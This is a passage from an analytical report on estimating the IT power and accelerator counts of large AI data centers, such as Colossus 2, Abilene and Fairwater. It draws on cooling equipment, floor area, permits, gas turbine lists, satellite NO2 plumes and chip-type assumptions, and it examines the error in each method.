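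When a site has both chillers and cooling towers, an analyst also risks counting the same heat twice. An air-cooled chiller releases heat directly into the outdoor air, so the analyst can add its capacity to that of the towers. A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to a cooling tower, so adding their capacities would count that heat twice.

### Condensers at Fairwater and hidden fans at Amazon

The largest error that Epoch AI describes was in its estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. The analysts mistook the equipment there for cooling towers, and the formula for towers gave 1.5 GW. They recognized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

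The error was in the expected direction, since a formula based on evaporating water assigns too much capacity to a dry fan. Dividing 1.5 GW by four, the ratio in the cubic-meter-of-air example, gives 375 MW. Epoch AI puts the whole of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at 321 MW of IT power. The two sites may differ in size, and the factor of four is only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that confusing the two types of equipment could account for an error this large. Mistaking towers for dry coolers would instead produce an underestimate, which is harder to notice because a modest figure doesn't look absurd.

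Better photographs would help only if they showed a feature that distinguishes the two types. Other evidence may settle the question more easily. Cooling towers need a steady supply of water, so a water permit might show whether a site has them, but checking this requires access to local records. Epoch also sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to identify the exact type of cooling, which requires flying near the site.

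Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside to count, but Epoch AI says such a building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. The lack of visible fans therefore doesn't rule out a large cluster. The cooling system is hard to analyze from directly above, and the current model doesn't cover it.

This gap affects some of the largest sites. From June 2025 until Colossus 2 overtook it in June 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site had the highest IT power in Epoch AI's data. Analysts have to estimate the power of a standard Amazon building from other evidence, such as permits or the chips the company is known to have. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as owners fit more computing power into each building. If that is right, the gap will shrink for new buildings, but existing ones will remain hard to assess.

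### Estimating power from floor area

A building's size is visible even when its cooling equipment isn't. The simplest way to estimate power from size is to multiply the floor area by a typical power density, meaning facility power per square meter.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) reports such densities. It covers 403 sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025, 397 of which had a known power capacity. The average capacity was 39.9 MW. The median density was 1.56 kilowatts per square meter, and the middle half of the sites fell between 1.11 and 2.14.

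An analyst who multiplied each site's floor area by the median density would be within a factor of about 1.4 at half the sites. Epoch AI expects its own estimates to be that close at 80% of sites. Floor area alone is therefore noticeably less accurate than the cooling method, but it is still informative for an analyst with no other evidence.

Guidi and colleagues used a more elaborate method to estimate the six missing capacities. They predicted each facility's power from its floor area, the local climate, and its balancing authority, which matches electricity supply and demand in the region. Their model was a gradient-boosted regression tree, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

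The researchers tested the model by training it on some of the sites and predicting the capacity of the others. The table shows the results. R² is the share of the variation in capacity that the model explains. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the test sites' average capacity for every one. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, and the root mean squared error gives large errors more weight.

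| Sites held out for the test | R² | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 0.807 | 8.13 MW | 12.49 MW |
| Repeated random 15% samples | 0.491 | 10.40 MW | 19.95 MW |
| Whole balancing authorities | 0.667 | 12.33 MW | 18.00 MW |
| Whole states | 0.609 | 11.83 MW | 18.38 MW |
| Whole climate categories | 0.279 | 13.51 MW | 27.15 MW |

The result of the single random test is misleadingly good. When the researchers repeated the test with other random samples, R² fell from 0.807 to 0.491. They present the first result only as an illustration.

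The model's mean absolute error rose from 10.40 MW in the repeated random tests to 12.33 MW on unfamiliar balancing authorities and 11.83 MW on unfamiliar states. Holding out whole regions should make prediction harder, because the model can't learn from nearby data centers, which often resemble the one it has to predict. R² was nevertheless higher in the regional tests than in the random ones. Guidi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because capacities vary less within a region, which affects R².

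The researchers consider the test on unfamiliar climates the most appropriate guide to how the model would perform in places the data don't cover. In that test, the model explained only 28% of the variation and missed by an average of 13.5 MW, about a third of the average site's capacity. They describe the model as a practical way to fill in a few missing values and don't recommend it for predicting the capacity of new sites in general.

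The average bias was small, no more than about 2 MW in any test. It could be much larger at new sites that are consistently denser than the old ones, as many AI data centers may be.

The test is also limited because the capacities it treated as true came from Baxtel, a company that compiles data-center information from news reports, satellite images, contact with operators and other sources. The test therefore measures how well the model reproduces Baxtel's database. This is useful, but it doesn't check the predictions against securities filings or electricity meters.

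The method is especially risky for large AI sites. Guidi and colleagues note that newer AI facilities can be substantially more power-dense than earlier cloud facilities, and their data can't separate AI sites from general-purpose ones. A regression tree also has trouble predicting values far outside its training data. A model trained on sites that average 40 MW would be unlikely to predict a gigawatt for Colossus 2, whatever floor area the analyst entered.

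A building that its owner calls an AI data center may not have a higher power density than other data centers. The Federation of American Scientists gives the planned 100 MW site at Ajman a footprint of 100,000 square meters. At the median US density, that area would correspond to 156 MW of facility power. If the 100 MW is facility power, the estimate is 56% too high. If it is IT power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the planned facility power is 140 MW and the estimate is only 11% too high. Both comparisons assume that the footprint equals the total floor area, which would be wrong for a building with several floors.

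The number of floors is hard to estimate from above because a photograph of a finished building shows only its roof. A clear image taken during construction, before the roof is on, can reveal more. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst may be able to see the planned rack layout on the foundations and estimate how many rows the building will contain.

Floor area can also serve as a rough check on a cooling estimate. Guidi and colleagues attribute 3.5 terawatt-hours of annual electricity use to eight hyperscale sites in Nebraska, assuming that average use is 58% of capacity. These figures imply an average capacity of about 86 MW per site, and the average floor area is 51,000 square meters. Epoch's figure of 79 MW of IT power for one Omaha building corresponds to 95 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. This is much closer to the 86 MW average than the building's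 210.5 MW of cooling capacity is, which gives some support to the view that Google has installed more cooling than it needs.

The same kind of check exposes the error at Fairwater. At the median density, a facility power of 1.5 GW would require about 960,000 square meters of floor, equal to the area of 47 median-sized hyperscale data centers. Even at five times that density, the building would need 192,000 square meters. Floor area can reveal an error this large, but not one of 20% or 30%, because the normal variation between buildings is too great.

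## Inferring power from permits, substations and gas turbines

A data center's electrical supply limits its computing, as its cooling does. The two limits depend on different equipment, so an analyst can estimate both and check one against the other. The electrical supply is also documented in more records, because permits and utility requests give figures in megawatts.

### What each record limits

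None of these records shows how much power a site uses.

| Record | What it states | What it limits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup-generator permit | Number and size of planned diesel generators | The load that could keep running in a blackout | The owner may buy spares, or protect only part of the site |
| Turbine permit | Number and size of gas turbines the owner may install | The power the owner may lawfully generate | The owner may install more, fewer or none |
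| Substation rating | Maximum power the transformers can pass on | Supply from the grid | On-site generators add to it, and some of the rating may be spare |
| Utility load request | Power a customer wants by a future date | Planned supply from the grid | The customer may delay, shrink or drop the plan |
| List of installed equipment | Generators already on site | The power the site can generate | Some machines may be idle or in reserve |

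Backup generator capacity can overstate or understate facility power. Suppose the imaginary hall, which has 31.9 MW of facility power, has a permit for 16 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each. Thirteen could carry the whole hall and three are spares, so an analyst who takes the 40 MW total as facility power will be 25% too high. If the owner backs up only part of the hall and installs eight generators, the same method will give a figure 37% too low. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity often matches peak power but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a blackout, so full backup matters less there than at a bank.

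Load requests are even weaker evidence. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, because xAI had not yet submitted a final request. A year later, the site had no utility power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Filings by Entergy, the utility for Meta's Louisiana campus, also describe power for a site that isn't running yet.

### A substation and 35 turbines at Colossus 1

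In July 2024 the Memphis utility marked two substations on a satellite image of Colossus 1. An 8 MW substation stood northeast of the building, and a 150 MW substation was planned to the northwest. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation to the southeast, about as large as the northwestern one, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

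The utility's figure for the additional supply was 150 MW, so the error ratio is 1.00. But the test wasn't blind, because the utility gave its figure in May 2025, five months before the satellite took the picture, and the Federation's report cites both. In the same statement, the utility said that 142 MW of the existing supply came through the northwestern substation. An analyst who used that value as the reference would have estimated 142 MW for the third substation, about 5% too low.

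Both answers are close, but one comparison is weak evidence. With one success out of one, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the method's success rate is 5%. The method is also uncertain because two substations of equal area can contain transformers of different ratings. The utility's 150 MW is what it expected to supply, and the equipment may be able to carry more.

Turbine permits gave a worse estimate at the same site. xAI had permission for 15 turbines when an aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025 showed 35 there. The photograph was taken on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines. It does not show how many of them were running.

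The later records agree more closely. The 300 MW from the grid and the 198 MW from the remaining turbines total 498 MW, 5% more than the 476 MW of facility power implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Cleanview also counts 119 Tesla Megapack batteries, which can deliver roughly 120 MW, but they only return energy that a turbine or the grid has already produced. Counting them as another source would raise the total to 618 MW, 30% above the estimated need.

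### Six figures for a building in Abilene

Epoch AI's six estimates of facility power for a building at the Stargate site in Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW. Over eight buildings, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is 408 MW, more than the entire IT power of Colossus 1. If Epoch's chosen estimate of 147 MW is right, the six estimates have error ratios between 0.95 and 1.29.

Epoch AI's methodology describes the values only by type, as direct reports or results of its cooling and chip models. The evidence on Epoch's page for the site allows similar calculations, but the results may not be among Epoch's six values. The table uses a peak PUE of 1.4, the usual factor of 1.14 for networking and storage, and the 1.9 kW per processor implied by SpaceX's filing.

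| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| IT power reported by Crusoe, the site's developer | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| IT power Oracle says it has delivered | 618 MW ÷ 6 × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Chips in one building | 50,000 × 1.9 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 | 152 MW |
| The site's two substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the figures may all derive from Crusoe's plans. Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times Crusoe's 103 MW, and Oracle owns the chips rather than the buildings, so it may be repeating the developer's design value, in which case the two rows count as one piece of evidence. Crusoe's 2024 impact report also gave the number of GPUs, so the chip calculation probably starts from the same company's plans. The substation figures come from a separate source, a construction company's profile of the project,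 but whoever sized the substations presumably did so for the load Crusoe expected.

The estimate from the chillers is the most likely to be independent, since analysts can count them without the owner's cooperation. It would be less independent if Abilene was among the sites Epoch used to tune its cooling model. The six values therefore probably amount to two or three independent estimates, though their wide spread is some evidence that Epoch didn't just repeat the same number.

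Abilene also shows that relying on substation capacity can underestimate a site's power. In September 2025, only the 200 MW substation was ready. Epoch judged it sufficient for the first two buildings, although its own figure for their peak demand is 294 MW. Five gas turbines next to the buildings, with five more under construction, could have supplied the rest. An analyst who treated the substation's capacity as the limit for both buildings would have estimated 100 MW of facility power for each, 32% below Epoch's figure of 147 MW.

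### Counting the turbines at Southaven

Colossus 2 depends on gas turbines far more than Abilene does. Its turbines are about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on land owned by an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech. An analyst who examined only the data center's lot, or searched for permits only under xAI's name, could miss the entire power plant.

Permits would have been misleading in any case. Mississippi let the company run turbines on trailers without an air permit if each stayed no longer than a year. The permit it issued on March 11, 2026 covers 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 GW, but Cleanview found that none had been installed by mid-May. On the day the state issued the permit, the site had 27 temporary turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 576 MW, less than half the permitted capacity.

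The best available ground truth for the temporary turbines is the list attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), number 7739-26, of July 30. It gives the type, nameplate capacity, expected output and arrival date of all 69 turbines. MZX Tech supplied the information and had some reason to prefer late dates, because most of the turbines must shut down within a year of arriving. Still, an outsider can use the list to work out how many turbines were on site on any given day and check the accuracy of earlier published counts.

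Several of those counts came from one lawsuit. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed on April 14, alleged 27 turbines. The count was 33 when the NAACP (2026) asked for an emergency injunction on May 6, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Rozier, in *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, then reported that the state regulator had confirmed 46. Court filings put the number at 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

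Cleanview counted an estimated 59 gas turbines in satellite images from May 13. In July, Stanciuc (2026) gave the same number in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, which relayed a Reuters report on correspondence between regulators and xAI's representatives.

| Count | Date | Number given | Number in the order's list | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | April 14, 2026 | 27 | 37 | 0.73 |
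| State regulator | May 2 | 46 | 51 | 0.90 |
| Injunction request | May 6 | 33 | 54 | 0.61 |
| Satellite images | May 13 | 59 | 58 | 1.02 |
| Court filings | Mid-May | 57 | 58 | 0.98 |
| Regulators' correspondence | Published July 14 | 59 | 67 | 0.88 |

Most of the large errors come from old information rather than bad counting. According to the order's list, there were 33 turbines on March 25, so the number in the injunction request was correct for that date but six weeks old. The complaint's count of 27 had been correct until March 23. The company brought in 31 turbines in the 47 days from March 24 to May 9, about two every three days, so a count could be five short after a week.

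Stanciuc's headline has a similar problem. xAI acknowledged 27 turbines in January, and the list also shows 27 from January 6 onward. That figure was out of date by July, but it wasn't an undercount when xAI gave it.

The state's figure of 46 is a more instructive error because it looks like an official count. Taft (2026), in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, describes a spreadsheet that a consultant emailed to the regulator, showing 19 new turbines and a total of 46, so the regulator's confirmation only repeated the operator's information. The later list has 45 turbines on May 1 and 51 on May 2, so the spreadsheet may give the total partway through a day when turbines were being added. Rozier adds that the regulator didn't require xAI to report new turbines of this kind.

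Only Cleanview's count came from looking at the site on a known date, and it was off by one. Cleanview probably made the count without seeing the dated list, since its account of the site stops in May and the list appeared at the end of July. The close match also supports the list, at least for that date, because if the company had recorded many turbines as arriving later than they did, the image would have shown more turbines than the list. However, errors can cancel out in a total. An analyst who overlooked one turbine and mistook two other machines for turbines would also be off by one.

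Capacity was harder to estimate than the number of turbines. Cleanview put the 59 turbines at about 1.3 GW. That is 11% below the total nameplate capacity of the 58 turbines on the list (1,461 MW) and 6% below their expected output (1,387 MW). The turbines range from 16.48 to 30 MW, and some models come in several ratings. For example, the list includes General Electric TM2500s rated at 20, 25 and 30 MW.

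Advocates' figures need the same care about units. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* put the first 27 turbines at up to 495 MW. That is 14% below their nameplate total but only 2% below their expected output, which suggests the figure is for what the turbines could deliver at the site.

### Why 1,771 MW of turbines exceeds 946 MW of computing

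By August the 69 turbines had a nameplate capacity of 1,771 MW, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). The order's own column adds up to 1,776 MW, a negligible difference. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power at Colossus 2 had stayed at 946 MW since mid-June. An analyst who mistook the turbine total for IT power would have overestimated it by almost 90%.

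Comparing figures from matching dates removes much of the gap. The table converts Epoch's estimates of IT power to facility power using its default peak PUE of 1.4, because the turbines power the cooling as well as the computers.

| Date | Turbines | Nameplate capacity | Expected output | Epoch's IT power | Facility power at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 364 MW | 239 MW | 335 MW |
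| April 6, 2026 | 37 | 876 MW | 805 MW | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 MW | 1,432 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW | 1,702 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

In mid-June, expected output exceeded the estimated facility power by only 108 MW, or 8%. That is a slim reserve for a site that has no grid connection and whose turbines sometimes need repair. The order's expected output also assumes air at 59 °F, but Memphis is much hotter in summer, and turbines lose power in warm air because it is thinner. A loss of 10% would have left 1,289 MW in June, slightly less than the estimated facility power. Either the peak PUE is below 1.4 or the site couldn't have run everything at full power on a hot afternoon.

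The gap widened in July, when nine more turbines arrived with a combined output of 270 MW. The order required eleven of the oldest turbines, with an expected output of 273 MW, to stop running between August 18 and 28. The July arrivals would replace nearly all of that output, so the total of 69 probably includes old turbines and replacements that overlapped for a few weeks. The company may also have been preparing for growth. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) quotes SpaceX's plan to add more than 400 MW of "compute power" at Colossus 2.

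The order's nameplate total exceeds Epoch's figure for IT power in July by 830 MW. About 74 MW of that gap is the difference between nameplate and expected output. Another 378 MW would go to cooling and power losses, if the peak PUE is right. The remaining 378 MW is reserve, overlap or preparation.

The turbine list is more useful as an upper limit on power than as an estimate. When Elon Musk announced a gigawatt-scale cluster in January 2026, the 27 turbines at Southaven had an expected output of 505 MW. Cleanview found no utility power at Colossus 2 as late as May, so the site is very unlikely to have had more than 505 MW in January. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that supports 361 MW of IT power. Satellite images at the time suggested about 350 MW of cooling. Both limits rule out a gigawatt-scale cluster in operation, and they come from different equipment on different plots of land.

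### Measuring turbine exhaust from orbit

A list or photograph of turbines doesn't show whether they are running, but measuring their heat or exhaust can. Earthjustice has published thermal drone footage of turbines operating at Southaven. Gauld and colleagues, who work at MIT and at Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit that tracks emissions, measured exhaust with a satellite instrument.

Burning gas at high temperature combines nitrogen and oxygen from the air into nitrogen oxides (NOₓ), mainly nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). NASA's TEMPO instrument stays above the same part of the Earth and measures the NO₂ in the air below every hour, in pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometers. It can detect a plume of NO₂, although its pixels are far too coarse to show a turbine.

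The researchers first compared April to July 2025, before the plant began operating, with the same months of 2026. The average amount of NO₂ above each square centimeter of ground within 10 km of the plant rose by 50%. Slower winds can let pollution build up, but wind speed was only about 15% lower. The Tennessee Valley Authority's nearby gas plant emitted only about 20 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour in both periods. The new turbines were therefore the likely cause of the increase.

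To turn the plume into an emission rate, the researchers first collected the cloud-free hourly images for each two-week period and discarded those with wind below 3 meters per second. They rotated the remaining images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, which kept the plume in the same place, then averaged them to cancel random noise. To remove the city's own pollution, they made the same kind of average from images taken before the turbines arrived and subtracted it.

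They then added up the NO₂ across the plume at various distances from the plant and multiplied each sum by the wind speed. If the plume contains 20 grams of NO₂ per meter of its length and the wind blows at 5 meters per second, 100 grams pass any point each second, or 360 kg per hour. They multiplied the result by 1.38 to include the NO that TEMPO doesn't measure, which in this example gives 497 kg per hour.

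Estimates are too low both close to the turbines, where much of the NO has not yet turned into NO₂, and far away, where the nitrogen oxides have begun to turn into nitric acid. The researchers therefore averaged only the highest fifth of the estimates along the plume. Using the highest 30% or 10% instead changed the Colossus 2 results by less than 1%.

Gauld and colleagues could test their method because many US power plants continuously record emissions in their smokestacks. They compared two-week satellite estimates for seven such plants with the smokestack records from December 2024 to June 2026. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, an error ratio of 0.56. The factor at individual plants ranged from 1.44 to 1.89, so the bias was fairly consistent. An analyst who has measured such a bias against ground truth can remove most of it by multiplying the estimates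 by a single correction factor.

For Colossus 2, the average uncorrected estimate after February 2026 was 489 kg per hour. Multiplying by the correction factor of 1.78 gives 870 kg per hour, with a standard error of 165. This error combines the uncertainty of the correction factor (68 kg per hour) with the spread among 11 two-week periods (150 kg per hour). Emissions changed over those months, so the spread includes some real variation, and the average may be a little more certain than the error implies. However, a correction measured at remote power plants might not hold exactly for a plant at the edge of Memphis, where the researchers had to subtract the background differently.

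The results give evidence of how much of the fleet was running, which the equipment list does not. The researchers first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg per hour, and emissions peaked at about 1,250 ± 235 kg per hour in August 2026. Emissions rose later than installed capacity, which suggests that xAI ran only part of the fleet for some of that time.

Converting the emissions into megawatts is much less certain. Gauld and colleagues report 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour for the turbines without catalytic controls, but they calculated this by dividing emissions by installed capacity, which assumes the turbines always ran at full power. An analyst therefore can't use the figure to work out how hard they were running.

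Estimating power from exhaust would require an outside figure for emissions per megawatt, and the available one disagrees with the satellite result. Earthjustice put the potential emissions of the 33 turbines at 2,508 tons a year. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 0.34 kg per hour for each megawatt of nameplate capacity. Dividing the satellite result by the average capacity of all the turbines on site gives about 0.75 kg per hour per megawatt. Either the turbines were dirtier than the plaintiffs' calculation assumed or the satellite estimate is too high. Until this is resolved, a power estimate based on exhaust could be wrong by a factor of two.

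With good emission controls, the satellite would not detect the plant at all. Selective catalytic reduction uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had this equipment, but all 41 permanent ones must have it. At their permit limits, those 41 would together emit about 47 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour. The satellite average is about 19 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 26.

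Gauld and colleagues say they couldn't detect emissions of 47 kg per hour. The random error in a single two-week estimate is 213 kg per hour, more than four times that amount. At the permitted rate, a plant would need roughly 14 GW of capacity to emit 530 kg per hour, the level at which the researchers first saw a plume.

Satellites can miss even uncontrolled turbines if there are few of them. Eleven turbines without catalytic controls, with a combined nameplate capacity of 290 MW, stood at Southaven from the end of August 2025, but the satellite data showed no plume until December. At 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would have emitted about 270 kg per hour at full power, not much more than the random error. TEMPO covers only North America, though Gauld and colleagues expect instruments in low orbit to allow similar measurements elsewhere. The method also doesn't work for a data center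 that runs entirely on grid power, because it has no turbine plume of its own.

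## Converting power into a number of accelerators

To turn an estimate of IT power into a number of accelerators, an analyst has to know how much power each accelerator accounts for. Epoch AI uses one formula, which works in both directions:

IT power = number of accelerators × server power per accelerator × 1.14

Number of accelerators = IT power ÷ (server power per accelerator × 1.14)

The factor of 1.14 accounts for the power used by networking, storage and other machines outside the AI servers. Epoch chose it after consulting experts and examining the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server, and applies it to every type of chip. If the true factor at some site were 1.25, the formula would give about 10% too many accelerators. Server power can cause larger errors because it differs so much between chips.

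### One building at Abilene

Epoch AI lists the first building at Abilene as having 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 GB200-generation GPUs, counting each B200 as one GPU. That is 2.06 kW of IT power per GPU, of which 1.81 kW is server power. The building's computing capacity is about 127,000 H100e, or 2.54 H100e per GPU.

Only part of the 2.06 kW goes to the GPU. For chips in servers that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to get IT power, a factor it took from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72. At Abilene, that factor implies about 1.18 kW for the GPU, 0.62 kW for the rest of its server, and 0.25 kW for equipment outside the server. Dividing 103 MW by the power of the GPU alone would give 87,000 GPUs, 74% too many.

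Colossus 2 provides a rough check on the power per GPU. SpaceX's filing implies a server power of 1.9 kW for GPUs of the same generation. With that value, the formula gives about 47,500 GPUs for the Abilene building, 5% fewer than 50,000. Rounding in the companies' figures could explain the difference. But both sites use Nvidia's equipment, so the match provides little evidence about how well the formula works for Google's or Amazon's chips.

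### Assuming the wrong chip

An analyst might have the right power figure for the Abilene building but think it contains H100s, from Nvidia's previous generation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power requirement of 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per GPU, citing the data sheet of an Nvidia server. If that figure is server power, the IT power is 1.37 kW per GPU.

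| Chip assumed | IT power per chip | Chips in 103 MW | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 generation (correct) | 2.06 kW | 50,000 | 127,000 H100e |
| H100 (wrong) | 1.37 kW | 75,000 | 75,000 H100e |
| Error ratio | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

An analyst who assumed H100s in a building full of the newer GPU would report 51% too many chips and 41% too little computing capacity, because the newer GPU draws more power but performs more operations per watt. Assuming the newer GPU in a building full of H100s would give a third too few chips and 69% too much computing capacity. An owner with 75,000 H100s therefore ranks above one with 50,000 newer GPUs by number of chips, but far below by H100e.

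Mistaking one chip type for another does not always change the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's data on the largest sites lists Colossus 1 at 200,000 H100e in February 2025, when it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The two chips therefore count equally in H100e, so an analyst who confused them would still get the right capacity.

An analyst who knows the accelerator type can still assume the wrong power per accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a heat load of approximately 10 MW for a facility with 10,000 H100e, or 1 kW per H100. Treating that as the IT power per H100 would give an estimate of 103,000 H100s for the Abilene building, 37% more than the 75,000 in the table. The power per H100e also depends on the chip. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, 10,000 H100e would need only about 8 MW.

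### Inferring the type from purchases and dates

When the owner of a data center's chips hasn't disclosed their type, Epoch AI infers it from what it believes that company was buying one quarter before the building opened. The owner may not be the company that uses the chips. At Abilene, an analyst would check Oracle's purchases, although OpenAI uses the site. If a landlord keeps its tenant's name secret, the analyst may not know whose purchases to check.

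The assumed delay matters most when an owner is changing from one generation of chips to the next. A company might buy only H100s until December and only B200s from January, then open a 103 MW building in May. An assumed delay of one quarter implies that the building contains B200s, or about 127,000 H100e. If the company had kept the chips in storage for another quarter, the building would contain H100s, or only 75,000 H100e.

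The dates at Abilene are consistent with a delay of about a quarter. OpenAI said that Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, and Crusoe, the site's developer, announced on September 30 that the first phase was live. This only weakly supports the assumption, because Crusoe didn't say that the first building was full, and Epoch dates the building's full operation to late September partly because it believes three months were enough to install 50,000 GPUs.

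Google's sites show how strongly the inferred accelerator type can affect an estimate. Epoch assigns 79 MW of IT power to the first building at each of three sites in Nebraska and Iowa. Its first values for computing capacity, all from the second half of 2024, are 80,000 H100e at Papillion, 65,000 at Omaha and 38,000 at Council Bluffs. If each value describes one 79 MW building, the highest is more than twice the lowest for the same power, and the difference would come from which TPUs the analysts assumed.

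For Omaha as a whole, Epoch AI infers four types of TPU (v5e, v5p, v6e and v7) from chip availability and efficiency. It lists no company disclosure, so Omaha can't be used to test the inference. The forecast for the site depends even more on the choice of chip, because Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 computing capacity will grow to 4.5 times its current level while IT power grows to only 1.7 times. Most of that growth in capacity would have to come from more efficient chips.

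Ownership records can also make the reasoning circular. An analyst might guess that a building contains B200s, add them to the owner's total, and later use that total to identify the building's chips. The total will support the guess even if it is wrong, and the error may spread to the estimate for the owner's next building.

Epoch AI's records of Amazon's and xAI's chips both draw on its own analysis of the companies' data centers. Epoch AI's rule of using only the independent parts of the ownership data is sound, but the methodology doesn't identify those parts, so outsiders can't easily judge how much evidence remains for a particular owner. Amazon is also difficult because its standard buildings have no visible fans from which to estimate power.

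Comparing estimates with purchase data from an independent source can also reveal errors. If an analyst's estimates for all of a company's sites add up to more B200s than the company bought, at least one estimate is too high.

### Mixed generations and unused capacity

The simple formula assumes that a single type of accelerator accounts for all the IT power, which isn't true at Colossus 1. SemiAnalysis puts the site at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. The older chips need 274 MW at 1.37 kW each, and the newer ones need 62 MW at 2.06 kW each. The total is about 335 MW, close to Epoch's estimate of 340 MW. The same chip counts give 276,000 H100e, which matches Epoch's figure. The arithmetic is therefore consistent, but this doesn't test remote estimation, because the analysts had the company's statements about the chips.

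Estimating the number of chips from power is much harder at a site with a mix of chip types. An analyst who knew only that Colossus 1 used 340 MW could conclude that it had 249,000 H100s or 165,000 GB200s. The second answer would overstate its computing capacity by 52%, at 419,000 H100e. Even an analyst who knew that both types were present couldn't work out the number of each, since many combinations add up to 340 MW. A small share of newer chips matters because the GB200s are only 13% of the accelerators at Colossus 1 but provide 28% of its computing capacity.

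Some of the IT power may go to ordinary servers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that most data centers also host work unrelated to AI. If such work takes 30% of a site's IT power, an analyst who assigns all the IT power to accelerators will overestimate their number by 43%. Epoch AI reduces this risk by mostly limiting its database to data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, which are more likely to specialize in AI.

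New buildings can also be nearly empty. When a satellite photographed Abilene on June 28, 2025, the first building already had its chillers, but Oracle had only recently begun delivering racks. An analyst who converted the cooling capacity into chips that day could have reported 50,000 GPUs when few were inside. Epoch counted no computing capacity there until late September. If the racks arrived at a steady rate, the building was about half full in mid-August.

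Colossus 1 filled faster, with its computing capacity rising from 25,000 H100e on August 11, 2024, to 100,000 on September 2 in Epoch's data. An analyst who assumed on August 11 that the site had already reached its September level would have overestimated its capacity by a factor of four.

A building may have spare capacity even when it is full. Each building at Google's Omaha site has more than twice the cooling needed for Epoch's estimate of its IT power, so converting cooling capacity directly into a number of TPUs would probably give far too high a figure. Unless analysts correct for them, ordinary servers, empty racks and spare cooling all bias the estimated number of accelerators upward.

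### The objection from Heim and Pilz

Heim and Pilz made their objection in late 2024, about a year before Epoch AI launched its database. As the Federation of American Scientists summarizes it, an image reveals little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption.

They mainly doubted how much images can show about a data center's contents. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote with others earlier that year, says most data centers are easy to identify from above, although some may be underground or inside other industrial facilities. It also argues that finding a data center doesn't show which AI models it hosts, and that learning this would require the owner to monitor and report how its computers are used.

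The Federation of American Scientists defends using images to check construction and broadly estimate capacity, but agrees that they are poorly suited to measuring computing. Its reply applies mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. If 50 MW refers to IT power, a site of that size could hold about 24,000 GB200-generation GPUs.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each and train a model across many of them, so it recommends tracking the chips themselves. The evidence from Colossus and Abilene doesn't show whether hidden clusters can be found, because the locations of both sites were public.

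The US evidence answers much of the objection about power if the question is how much a site could use. Analysts have estimated cooling capacity accurately in the few cases where the true value is known, and Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Actual consumption is still hard to determine from an ordinary photograph, because a site looks much the same whether its computers are busy or idle. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that data centers tend to draw a high and steady load, so electricity records could help, but an analyst would need access to the utility's data.

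Evidence that images can reveal the number of chips is much weaker. If the cooling model's range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1 is IT power, it corresponds to between 97,000 chips (200 MW of GB200s) and 365,000 (500 MW of H100s). That range includes the company's figure of 230,000, but it would also include almost any other plausible number for a site of that size.

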